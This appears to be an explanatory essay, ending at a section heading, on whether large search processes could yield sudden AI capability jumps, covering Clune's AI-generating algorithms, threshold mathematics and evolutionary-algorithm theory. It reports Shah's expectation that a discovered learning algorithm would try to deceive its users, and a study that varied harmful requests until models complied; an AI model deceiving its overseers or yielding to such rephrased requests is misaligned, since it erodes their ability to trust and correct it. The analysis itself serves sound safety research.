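# Threshold effects and sudden capability gains in large search processes

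## What is the argument that a large search could become capable suddenly?

A search process proposes candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Researchers have used search processes to find robot controllers, learning algorithms, and layouts for neural networks (the systems of adjustable numbers behind most current AI). Most AI models instead get their abilities through gradient-based training, in which a computer uses calculus to adjust the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error.

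One argument in AI safety is that a large search may produce a capable system with less warning than gradient-based training would. A search could find little for a long time and then, past some amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations performed) or some number of candidates, find something far stronger than anything before it. A sudden jump would matter because people design protections around the systems they already know. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that in the extreme case, where capabilities go from human-level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, every existing safety measure might be obsolete overnight. That claim is about what would follow if self-improving AI advanced that quickly, so it gives no reason to expect such a jump from a search.

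### Search and gradients in miniature

Negrinho (2019), in *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*, explained search with an automatic chef. The chef designs some recipes, a person tastes each dish and reports back, and the chef uses the feedback to design better recipes. If a batch has twenty recipes, those twenty are the population, the set of candidates that a search holds or produces at one time. The taster's mark for each recipe is its fitness, the score that the search gives a candidate. A mark of six out of ten does not show whether more salt would have made it a seven, so the chef has to cook the saltier dish to find out. If many batches pass and no dish beats the best one so far, the search is on a plateau.

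For gradient-based training, take a model with one parameter, w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. The only training example is x = 2, y = 6, and w starts at 1, so the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 here. Because the slope is negative, raising w slightly will lower the error, and training can determine this without trying other values of w. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w moves it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28 and cuts the error to about 2.07.

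In practice, one method often runs inside the other. In a search over network layouts, an outer loop proposes layouts, and an inner loop trains each network, usually with gradients, to see how well it performs. More generally, the outer loop searches over designs or learning algorithms, and the inner loop is the learning or acting that each discovered design does.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes two kinds of outer loop. One adjusts a handful of legible settings in code that people wrote. The other does the real design work, and its makers cannot tell what the product is doing when they look at it. The argument for sudden gains concerns the second kind, because a search over a few settings has little room to produce surprising results.

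### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The argument has a definite source. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed that researchers stop trying to invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and instead build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the parts and their arrangement by itself. The proposal has three pillars:

- The algorithm searches for network architectures.
- It searches for the learning algorithms that those networks use, so that they become better at learning new tasks.
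- It generates the environments in which the networks learn, including the order in which they meet them.

Clune took biological evolution as proof that this kind of approach can work. He called the environments the least studied pillar and probably the hardest. He and his colleagues made an early attempt at generating them with POET, a program that creates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots while training the robots to cross them. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current robots nor too easy for any of them.

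Clune argued for inventing environments rather than scoring candidates for intelligence and keeping the best, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers on evolutionary search. If we started with bacteria and bred from those that did best on IQ tests, they would all score zero. The test would provide no signal until some creature already had about the intelligence of a human child, so the whole search up to that point would be one plateau. Clune thought it was even worse that a score can reward changes that lead to a dead end. He therefore preferred open-ended search, which has no final target and keeps producing new challenges along with solutions to them. He expected general intelligence to eventually turn up among the solutions.

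If nobody scores candidates for general intelligence, nobody can watch that score rise and be warned that general AI is close. Clune counted it an advantage that his approach needs no such measure, since people will know general AI when they see it. That may be so, but they would recognize it only after it had arrived.

### The step-change argument

Clune made the argument in the safety section of his paper. The version below puts his points in order and adds one from his earlier discussion of building blocks.

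1. An AI-generating algorithm is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to ours. Training a program to play Go has no such aim.
2. The process needs certain building blocks to be present together. Clune's examples include neurons that can change how fast other connections learn, separate niches in which different candidates compete, and a way for candidates to move between niches. Nobody yet knows the full list.
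3. While the list is incomplete, a given amount of compute may do very little of interest. Once someone combines the right blocks, the same amount of compute may set off the open-ended process.
4. A researcher has no sure way to recognise the right combination beforehand, and so "may not know they have finally stumbled upon the key ingredients until afterwards".

He concluded that this research is more dangerous than ordinary AI engineering because it is far more conceivable that a scientist could start an experiment, go to bed and wake to find that it had created sentient life, as in science fiction.

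The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, for which Clune offered no experiment or calculation. His closest support is an observation much earlier in the paper that the parts of an AI system interact non-linearly, so a module can work well with some partners and fail with others. If that is right, a nearly complete set of ingredients could perform about as badly as a poor one. But he was explaining why it is hard to build an intelligent machine by hand, and the point applies equally to that approach. Engineers who added the last missing part could also see a sudden improvement, though they would know which part they had added.

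His contrast with ordinary training has held up only in part. He wrote that no amount of compute spent on teaching a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text would suddenly make it sentient. He may be right about sentience, but systems that grew out of text generation can now do much more than generate text. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the program code for AI systems, though they check it line by line. So it is hard to maintain that only an AI-generating algorithm could develop capabilities its makers had not aimed for. His contrast is now a claim about how quickly such capabilities would appear and how much warning there would be.

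Clune hedged the argument heavily. He considered a sudden take-off unlikely "any time soon" and expected signs of much progress first. He also thought it possible that a large step-change would come when nobody believed an AI-generating algorithm was in sight. The natural way to reconcile these statements is that he thought a step-change without warning was possible but less likely than visible progress first. He didn't give a probability for either.

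The first of those hedges has since weakened. Clune is now a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms. It launched in 2026 with $650 million, and The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that it had published no technical results. In July 2026 Clune told Schlak that he saw about a ten percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a fifty percent chance within five. These estimates cover when it might arrive but not how abruptly. His public position on abruptness seems to have changed little. Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* still cites the 2019 paper for the danger that open-ended algorithms "can surprise us".

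### One good random choice, or a steady stream

Many people in AI safety would have read a shorter version of the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research in the field, where Yuxi Liu and Rohin Shah summarized Clune's paper. In their summary, "the giant computation makes one good random choice" and produces a very powerful learning algorithm that needs little data to master a new task.

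Clune attributes the sudden gain to a person changing the recipe, while Liu and Shah attribute it to a lucky choice made during the search, with the recipe unchanged. An experiment suggested by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* could test how much luck matters. It would run an open-ended search for a while, split it into copies that differ only in their random numbers, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If some copies improved sharply early on and others never did, that would favour the lucky-choice explanation. Ecoffet and colleagues made no claim about suddenness. They were concerned with whether anyone can predict or steer what such a search produces, and its products could be quite unpredictable even if it improved steadily.

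Shah had helped to summarise this argument but did not believe it. When a reader asked in the discussion below the newsletter how Clune's approach could ever end safely, Shah replied that he was pessimistic about the approach as the paper described it, mostly because the paper has general AI emerging abruptly from a huge computation. He thought such a jump less likely than a computation that keeps "spitting out better and better learning algorithms" while people get better at adapting them to real tasks. He expected that one of these algorithms would at some point try to deceive its users and fail. People would notice, and would then fix the problem, abandon the approach, or use only systems that are not too capable.

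In his reply, Shah predicted that intermediate algorithms will exist, that people will extract and use them, and that the first attempt at deception will be clumsy, but he did not argue for any of these predictions in that exchange. His main disagreement with Clune is over the first. If the space of learning algorithms has usable stepping stones (intermediate candidates from which a later, better one can be reached) all the way up, everyone will be able to see the search progress. But if a learner with one part missing is no better than a learner with ten parts missing, no progress will be visible until the end. POET gives Shah's view some support, because its rule that courses be neither too hard nor too easy deliberately supplies stepping stones. However, it does so for obstacle courses, which are made harder with wider gaps and taller stumps.

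### Missing ingredients and missing compute

Clune wrote of key building blocks "paired with sufficient computation", a phrase that covers two different triggers. Suppose a search succeeds once the compute a project has, C, reaches the compute its design needs, T. More hardware can then trigger success by raising C, and a better building block can do so by lowering T.

Suppose that the search needs T = 10³⁰ operations and the project can run C = 10²⁶. Closing the gap with hardware means multiplying the project's compute ten-thousandfold, which takes years and many visible chip orders. An idea that makes the search ten thousand times more efficient closes the same gap in an afternoon with no extra compute. Clune believed that either more compute or better ideas could trigger a sudden gain. He wrote that vastly more compute tomorrow would greatly raise his confidence that AI-generating algorithms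 would come first, and he predicted that a better understanding of the role of environments would reduce the compute required by orders of magnitude. His step-change passage, however, is about ingredients, since it describes the same amount of compute failing without the right ingredients and succeeding with them. Liu and Shah's version keeps the ingredients fixed and depends on compute and chance, because more compute gives the search more chances to succeed.

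People also disagree about which ingredient is scarce. Shah suspected it was the environments, because he thought the complexity of the real world had been crucial to human evolution and would be very hard to simulate. A commenter replied that one programmer had written the core of the game Minecraft in about two years of spare time, and that a small, competent team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world with ample complexity. If the commenter is right, compute is more likely to be the bottleneck. Neither offered a way to measure how much complexity is enough.

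### Three kinds of jump

"Sudden" has at least three meanings in this debate, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A jump within a run is a sudden rise in the best score as a single search proceeds. POET produced modest jumps when a robot was stuck on its course and a robot from another course took its place and eventually did much better. The lucky choice in Liu and Shah's summary and what Clune's sleeping scientist wakes up to are also jumps within a run. In describing a steady stream of better algorithms, Shah is mainly arguing against this kind of jump.

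A jump across budgets is a sudden difference in outcome between searches with slightly different amounts of compute or slightly different population sizes. It implies a threshold, a narrow range of compute or population size over which success goes from rare to usual. Clune hints at a threshold when he writes of "sufficient computation", but in that passage he mainly compares two experiments with equal compute and different ingredients, which is strictly a jump across designs. A researcher could see either kind of jump only by comparing one search with another.

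A jump in the measurement is a sudden rise in a reported score while the underlying ability changes gradually. For example, a test might count an answer as right only if ten steps in a row are right. A system that gets each step right half the time would get about 0.1 percent of answers right, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would get about 60 percent, so slow improvement in the steps can look like a sudden gain in ability. Neither Clune nor Shah means this kind of jump, though Clune's IQ test for bacteria comes close, since creatures could improve for a very long time while their score stayed at zero.

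One of the first two kinds of suddenness can occur without the other. A lottery winner becomes rich in a single moment, although each extra ticket had raised the chance of winning by the same small amount. Similarly, a search that depends on one good random choice could improve abruptly during a run even if its chance of success has no threshold in compute.

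## How does the chance of success rise as a search gets bigger?

The simplest search makes independent trials, each with the same probability p of success. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so N trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent trial has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 10 percent after about 105,000 trials, 50 percent after 693,000 and 90 percent after 2.3 million. A 90 percent chance takes about 22 times as many trials as a 10 percent chance. This ratio is the same for any success probability p, because a 10 percent chance needs ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p) trials and a 90 percent chance needs ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p), and dividing the second by the first leaves ln 0.1 / ln 0.9.

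Raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times as many trials, which is too wide a range to be much of a threshold. While the chance is small, it grows in proportion to the number of trials, N. If a project with a 1 percent chance multiplies its compute by ten, its chance rises to just under 10 percent, and another factor of ten raises it to 63 percent. Within a single run, though, success is abrupt. After 400,000 failures, the next trial is no more likely to succeed than the first was, although the failures are some evidence that p, the chance of success per trial, is low. Liu and Shah's "one good random choice" is a lucky hit of this sort.

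### All at once, or one part at a time

Suppose a design needs ten parts, and a random guess at any one part is right one time in a hundred. If the design does nothing until all ten are right, the chance that a trial succeeds is (1/100)^10, or 10⁻²⁰, and the average wait is 10²⁰ trials. At a billion trials a second, that is about 3,000 years. If the search can instead test each part separately and keep a correct one while it works on the next, each part takes 100 trials on average and the whole design takes about 1,000.

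*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) uses this contrast to answer the objection that evolution would have needed an impossible number of mutations. It treats a genome as a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Getting the whole word right in a single guess takes about K^L tries, but with natural selection the number falls to about K log L. It falls because the guesser learns after each round which letters are right and keeps them, a rule quoted in a blog post about the paper, Why Evolution Is True's *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010). The guesser tries all the missing letters in each round, so the ten-part design takes 230 rounds by this formula. The exact average is nearer 290, because the formula is less accurate for short words.

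That rule assumes a score that rises with each correct part, since without one the search has no basis for keeping partial progress. *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014) points out that the logarithmic time applies to a perfectly smooth fitness landscape with a single peak. A landscape maps each possible design to its fitness. Many real landscapes are rugged, because a change that helps one design can harm another.

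Clune's step-change argument resembles the all-at-once case, and Shah's steady stream of better algorithms resembles the case where the search keeps each part. But the all-at-once case supports Clune's argument less than this resemblance suggests, because a search that needs 10²⁰ trials has no sudden threshold. It almost always fails, and its chance of success rises over the same 22-fold increase in trials as in any other search that depends on one lucky hit. The sudden change comes if somebody adds a new ingredient, here a way to score the parts separately, which cuts the average number of trials from 10²⁰ to 1,000.

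### Steps that the search keeps but does not reward

A search can also make progress that its score does not show. Suppose success takes 25 steps in a fixed order. Each trial has a 1-in-100 chance of completing the next step, and the search never loses a completed step. The score stays flat until the last step is complete. The average wait is 2,500 trials. The chance of success rises from 10 percent at about 1,900 trials to 90 percent at about 3,200, which is only 1.7 times as many.

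The range narrows because long and short waits among the 25 partly offset each other. The total varies by about 20 percent of its mean, compared with about 100 percent for a single wait. In general, the relative variation falls as one over the square root of the number of steps.

| Steps needed | Extra trials to go from a 10% to a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 7.3 times |
| 5 | 3.3 times |
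| 10 | 2.3 times |
| 25 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 1.3 times |

Accumulated progress that nobody sees produces the sharpest thresholds, while a single lucky hit produces the most gradual one. A single hit with the same average wait as the 25-step search has p = 1/2,500. After 1,250 trials, the single hit has a 39 percent chance of having happened, while the 25-step search has about a 0.1 percent chance of having finished. After 5,000 trials, the single hit is at 86 percent and the 25-step search is almost certain to have finished. A lab that quadrupled its number of trials could therefore go from 25-step searches that nearly always fail to ones that nearly always work, even though every failed run had shown a flat score.

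One difficulty with this model is explaining how a search keeps a step that brings no benefit. Biological evolution can do it when a harmless mutation spreads by chance, and a program can do it by storing candidates just because they differ from the others. If a search loses steps much more readily than it gains them, the chance of success no longer rises sharply. The search repeatedly slides back towards the start, and the wait for the one attempt that gets through resembles the wait for a lucky hit, with a factor close to 22.

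In the 25-step search, the number of steps completed is a hidden progress measure, a quantity that improves steadily while the headline score stays flat. A search that depends on a single lucky hit has no such measure. But people could track progress this way only if they knew which steps to count before the search finished.

### How good is the best of N candidates?

Many searches score candidates on a scale instead of passing or failing them, so the size of the improvements matters as well as their timing. For independent draws, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2014) gives the typical best of N scores as the score that one draw in N would exceed. How fast this best score grows with N depends on the upper tail of the scores, meaning how quickly high scores become rare.

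| Upper tail | Chance of a score above x | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell curve) | falls faster than e^(−x) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 1/x² | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

For large N, the best score among N draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N) for a Gaussian distribution, as ln N for an exponential, and as N^(1/α) for a power law, where α sets how fast the tail thins out. According to the lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019), multiplying the number of draws by n adds ln n to the best score in the exponential case and multiplies the best score by n^(1/α) in the power-law case.

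Plateaus get longer as a search continues, whatever the shape of the tail. The Nth draw has a 1-in-N chance of being the best so far, so after N draws, a search has only an even chance of setting a new record in the next N. A long plateau is therefore normal and isn't evidence about the tail. The tail does affect how far the next record exceeds the old one. With Gaussian scores and a current best of 4.8, the margin averages about 0.2. With exponential scores, it averages 1, however high the current best. With a power law and α = 2, one new record in four is at least double the old one, and one in a hundred is at least ten times as high.

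A later review under the same title, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), shows that as N grows, the best score varies more between repeated searches if the tail is heavier than exponential, and less if it is lighter. Heavy tails produce leaps within a run, but they do not produce a threshold, because the typical best score grows smoothly with N, as N^(1/α).

Whether a tail is heavy also depends on the scale used for the score. If a score has an exponential tail, then e raised to that score has a power-law tail, although both rank the candidates identically. A jump in a score matters only if the score tracks something people care about, such as money earned or tasks completed.

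Evidence on real tails is limited and comes from choosing among a language model's answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of rewards, the quality scores given to such answers, closely fits a Gaussian, so the best reward should grow slowly with more answers. This may not hold for a search over learning algorithms, where a small design change could have a much larger effect. A high reward also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that picking the answer with the highest reward keeps improving accuracy as more answers are sampled if correct answers have the heavier tail of rewards, but can reduce accuracy if wrong answers do.

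### How abrupt successes add up to a smooth curve

Developers usually test a system on many problems at once. Suppose each problem has its own chance of success per trial, p. Each goes from unsolved to solved in a single trial, but this happens at different times for different problems, so the share solved can rise smoothly.

After N trials per problem, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of problems with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to N^(−b). To derive this, note that the average failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. Let the density of p near zero be C p^(b−1). Substituting z = Np, much as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

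average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−Np) C p^(b−1) dp = C N^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C Γ(b) N^(−b),

where Γ(b), the last integral, is a constant that does not depend on N. As a check, if p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the exact answer is 1/(N + 1).

This kind of improvement is smooth but takes many trials. On a single problem, each halving of the failure rate takes the same number of extra trials. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), each halving of the average failure rate across problems multiplies the number of trials by 2^(1/b), which is 4 when b = 0.5 and 32 when b = 0.2.

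For some other mixes of problems, the failure rate falls faster than any power of N. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) includes a short proof that this happens when very hard problems are scarce enough, with a density near p = 0 below C exp(−c/p^α) for some positive c and α. Problems with p = 0 are never solved, so they cap the success rate. If half the problems have p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0, the success rate can't exceed 50 percent, whereas 100 trials would solve practically all the problems if each had p = 0.1, the same average.

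The argument about sudden gains depends heavily on whether a powerful AI system is one discovery or thousands. If its usefulness is the sum of many separate discoveries, overall progress can be smooth even though each discovery is abrupt, which is close to what Shah expected. If its usefulness depends on one discovery with a very small p, a smooth average over other problems can't be used to predict when that discovery will come.

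### Repeated sampling from language models

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran essentially this experiment with now-outdated language models. They gave a model the same problem up to 10,000 times, without letting it build on earlier attempts, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This process is simpler than a search in which a language model revises earlier candidates, and it fits the independent-trials formula well. They used five sets of problems: two of mathematical word problems, and one each of formal proofs, competitive programming and bugs in real software.

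Coverage, the share of problems solved, rose smoothly on all five. On the programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH, the harder of the two sets of word problems. On the software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250.

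The exceptions included the Pythia models, which all scored zero on the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts. Nobody could tell from those zeros whether ten times as many attempts would have solved any. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to coverage also matched the data poorly in places, most of all on the formal proofs.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why average failures followed a power law when the formula for a single problem predicts an exponential fall. They plotted the Pythia results separately for each of 128 MATH problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem. Failures fell exponentially on each problem, and only the average followed a power law. They then proved that if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average falls as N^(−b) over N attempts.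 Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

They fitted the power law to −ln(average success), which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare. The exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). Halving the fitted quantity takes about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest. According to the fitted curves, 100 attempts per problem would solve about 4 percent of the problems with the smallest model and 47 percent with the largest. Training thus changes how much a search can gain from extra attempts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies this effect in a linear model simple enough to solve.

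Schaeffer and colleagues could also explain an exception to the power law. In an earlier study, researchers had repeatedly varied 159 harmful requests until an AI model complied. For most models the average success rate followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it rose faster. Every request had worked on that model within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

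The theorem leaves open why p is spread the way it is, and the evidence on that is weak. Schaeffer and colleagues conjectured that people deliberately build benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat patterns. *DecompRL* (2026) proposes that a problem has several hidden dimensions of difficulty and that the hardest one sets its overall difficulty, −log p. This reproduces the shape of the fitted curves, but it is an interpretation, not a test. If benchmark design is the main cause, much of the smoothness comes from how people chose the problems, and there is little reason to expect the discoveries on the way to a powerful learning algorithm to have a similar spread of difficulty.

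Coverage also assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer. For the word problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer with the highest reward, and a vote weighted by reward. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent at 100 attempts to 98.44 percent at 10,000, while the score of the method that gained most rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. So for more than half the problems, the attempts included a right answer that this method failed to select. A perfect checker would have raised the score by about 57 points without any new attempts. The search itself improved gradually, but a better way of scoring the attempts could still have produced a sudden gain in usable results.

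### How far a few attempts can predict

A smooth curve is reassuring only if people can extrapolate it to larger searches. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to forecast success at large numbers of attempts from limited samples, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) asked how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed shape of the curve. Using the public results of Brown and colleagues, they calculated every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that is consistent with what 16 attempts per problem would show. They assumed an unlimited number of problems, which favors the forecaster by removing ordinary sampling noise.

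| Problems and model | Failure at 16 attempts | Failure at 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| Grade-school word problems, Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% |

The widest range spans a factor of more than 2,600 because 16 attempts barely distinguish a problem with p = 1/1,000 from one with p = 1/100,000, since both almost always show 16 failures. With 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63 percent chance of being solved at least once and the second a 1 percent chance. Singh and Singh proved that testing more problems cannot, in general, remove this ambiguity. They constructed two mixes of problems that give exactly the same counts at 64 attempts, although with further attempts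 failures fall as a power law in one and exponentially in the other. More attempts per problem do help, and raising the number from 16 to 64 shrank the range for both MATH cases to about 3 or 4 percent of its earlier value.

In the programming case, the model failed to solve 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts each. These counts don't show whether those problems are impossible for the model or just very hard.

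The grade-school case shows how a smooth forecast can go wrong. A standard fitted curve predicted that about 1 in 100,000 sets of 1,000 attempts would contain no success, whereas Singh and Singh estimated about 2 in 1,000. Nearly all of these failures came from one of the 127 problems, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It had solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. The chance of solving the hard problem at least once reached 10 percent at 81 attempts and 90 percent at about 1,770, again a factor of 22.

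## Can population size itself set a threshold?

In the calculations so far, a bigger population only meant more trials. But many searches breed each batch of candidates from the best of the previous batch, so population size also affects whether the search keeps what it has found. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have proved that this can create a real threshold.

### A search that discards its parent

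The simplest proved case is the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm. The search keeps one string of n bits, the parent. In each round it makes λ copies, called children, and flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/n. The child with the highest score becomes the next parent, even if it is worse than the old one. The test problem, OneMax, scores a string by its number of ones. Changing any zero to a one raises the score, so the only local optimum is the string of all ones.

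Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, found a sharp threshold at λ = log n to base e/(e−1), or about 2.18 ln n. The expected number of trials grows exponentially below this threshold but only slightly faster than n above it. An earlier proof by Jägersküpper and Storch had located the threshold only to within a factor of 21, according to *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (Doerr, Witt and Yang, 2018).

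A rough derivation starts with a parent that has one wrong bit left. A child is an exact copy with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 1/e, and nearly all other children are worse. The chance that every child is worse, so that the search loses ground, is therefore about (1 − 1/e)^λ. To be better, a child must flip the one wrong bit and no other, which has a probability of about 1/(en). The chance that at least one of λ children is better is about λ/(en). The two chances are equal when

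(1 − 1/e)^λ = λ/(en).

Taking logarithms and dropping the smaller terms gives Rowe and Sudholt's threshold. For n = 1,000, their formula gives λ ≈ 15, but the equation above balances at about 12 because the dropped terms still matter for strings this short. The table works through this case, and its last column treats the search as a random walk that gains or loses one bit at a time.

| Children per round (λ) | Chance that all are worse | Chance that one is better | Average trials to fix the last bit |
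|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% | more than 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 14,000 |
| 12 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4,400 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2,700 |

Increasing the number of children per round from 8 to 12 cuts the number of trials needed about 300-fold. A project limited to 100,000 trials would fail more than nine times in ten with 8 children per round and almost always succeed with 12. This 1.5-fold increase is much smaller than the 22-fold increase needed for a similar change with independent trials. The threshold is in population size and not in compute, because the project with 12 children divides the same number of trials into fewer, larger rounds.

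The score also changes much less than the waiting time. Gains and losses balance at about 958 ones out of 1,000 with 5 children per round, about 992 with 8, and about 997 with 10. The search would climb quickly and then hover just below the top. The threshold would matter in practice only if a string with 992 ones were worth far less than a perfect one.

The theorem is about very long strings. Antipov, Doerr and Yang (2019) state in *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* that a λ that is a fraction ε below the threshold makes the number of trials exponential in at least n^(ε/2), up to a constant. With n = 1,000 and λ 10 percent too low, n^(ε/2) is only 1.4, so the theorem gives almost no information about that case. The limit does apply to a wide range of problems, though. Doerr and colleagues note that a (1,λ) search with this mutation rate needs a λ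 of about this size to be efficient on any problem with a single best string.

### Many parents

The (μ,λ) algorithm keeps μ parents instead of one. It makes λ children from randomly chosen parents, and the best μ become the next parents. Its threshold is near λ = eμ, or about 2.7 children per parent.

Near the top of OneMax, a child of one of the best strings matches its parent with probability 1/e, and improvements are rare. With μ parents and λ children, the number of best strings is therefore multiplied by about λ/(eμ) each round. With 100 parents and 300 children, it grows by about 10 percent a round. With 250 children, it shrinks by about 8 percent a round until none are left. Doubling both numbers leaves the ratio unchanged, so a lab that scaled up the whole search would not cross the threshold between growth and shrinkage.

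Antipov and colleagues showed that close to the threshold λ = eμ, the outcome also depends on the size of μ. There, the number of best strings drifts up and down at random and takes about μ rounds to hit zero. If μ is well below √n, it hits zero before the search finds anything better, and the search is very slow even at exactly λ = eμ. If μ is well above n^(2/3), some better strings appear in time. Most of their lines of descent die out, but their slightly worse children replenish the level below, and the search succeeds in polynomial time. So increasing μ and λ together can help, but only if their ratio is already almost exactly at the threshold.

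### Keeping the best, or adjusting λ automatically

The threshold disappears if the search keeps its parent until a child at least equals it. This version, the (1+λ) algorithm, never moves to a worse solution, and on OneMax it works well even with one child per round. If the goal is to minimize the number of trials, λ = 1 is an optimal choice because each new child can build on the latest improvement, as *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) explains. More children per round save time only on hardware that can score many at once. As λ grows, total work stays about the same up to a cut-off and then rises, according to *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023).

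Jägersküpper and Storch also proved that if λ is a large enough multiple of ln n, the versions with and without the parent very probably behave identically for a long time. With that many children, at least one is almost always a copy of the parent, so a large population preserves the parent's string much as storing it would.

Sharp changes can still occur when a search keeps the best strings it finds. *Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited* (2016) considers problems in which turning any 0 into a 1 raises the score. If such a search flips each of n bits with probability c/n, it solves all of these problems in about n log n trials when c is below 1. For every c of 2.2 or more, at least one of them takes exponential time. Keeping the best can even cause problems when each string carries its own mutation rate. Doerr and colleagues describe searches in which a string with a high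 score and a harmful mutation rate survives for a very long time, because its children are almost never good enough to replace it.

The search can also adjust λ as it runs. Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt (2023), in *Self-adjusting Population Sizes for Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, studied a (1,λ) search that divides λ by a factor F after a round with an improvement and multiplies it by F^(1/s) after any other round. With F = 2 and s = 1, for example, λ halves after a success and doubles after a failure. They proved that for any fixed s below 1, the search solves OneMax in about n log n trials without anyone having to know the right λ. If s is 18 or more, the search almost always takes exponential time.

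Adjusting λ during the run removes the threshold in λ but creates a new one in s, at about 3.4 in the experiments. The popular "one-fifth rule" sets s = 4, which is too large. Improvements are easy early in a run, so λ keeps shrinking. With a large s, failures raise it again too slowly, and the search gets stuck far from the best string with few children per round.

### When a larger population does worse

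Chen, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, constructed a problem called TrapZeros on which large populations fail. Strings that begin with 00 score higher the longer their opening run of zeros, which leads the search to a dead end at all zeros. Strings that begin with 11 lead to the best string, all ones, but they score less than the 00 strings until they open with about (ln n)² + 2 ones, or about 50 for strings of length n = 1,000.

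The search holds N strings, makes N children, and keeps the best N of the combined set. A single string that starts with 11 has no 00 string to compete with, so it can lengthen its run of ones. A large starting population almost certainly contains 00 strings, which displace the 11 strings before any of them builds a run of the required length. The chance that no starting string begins with 00 is (3/4)^N, which is 13 percent for N = 7 and less than one in 10¹⁸ for N = 145.

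Chen and colleagues proved that with a population of one string, or a number proportional to ln n, the chance of finding the best string in a polynomial number of rounds is at least one over a polynomial in n. At least one of many small independent searches would therefore succeed. When the population size N is at least of the order of n/ln n, the chance is smaller than one over any polynomial in n. On this problem, a lab would do much worse by pooling its compute into one big population than by running many small ones.

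### Plateaus, bursts and the error threshold

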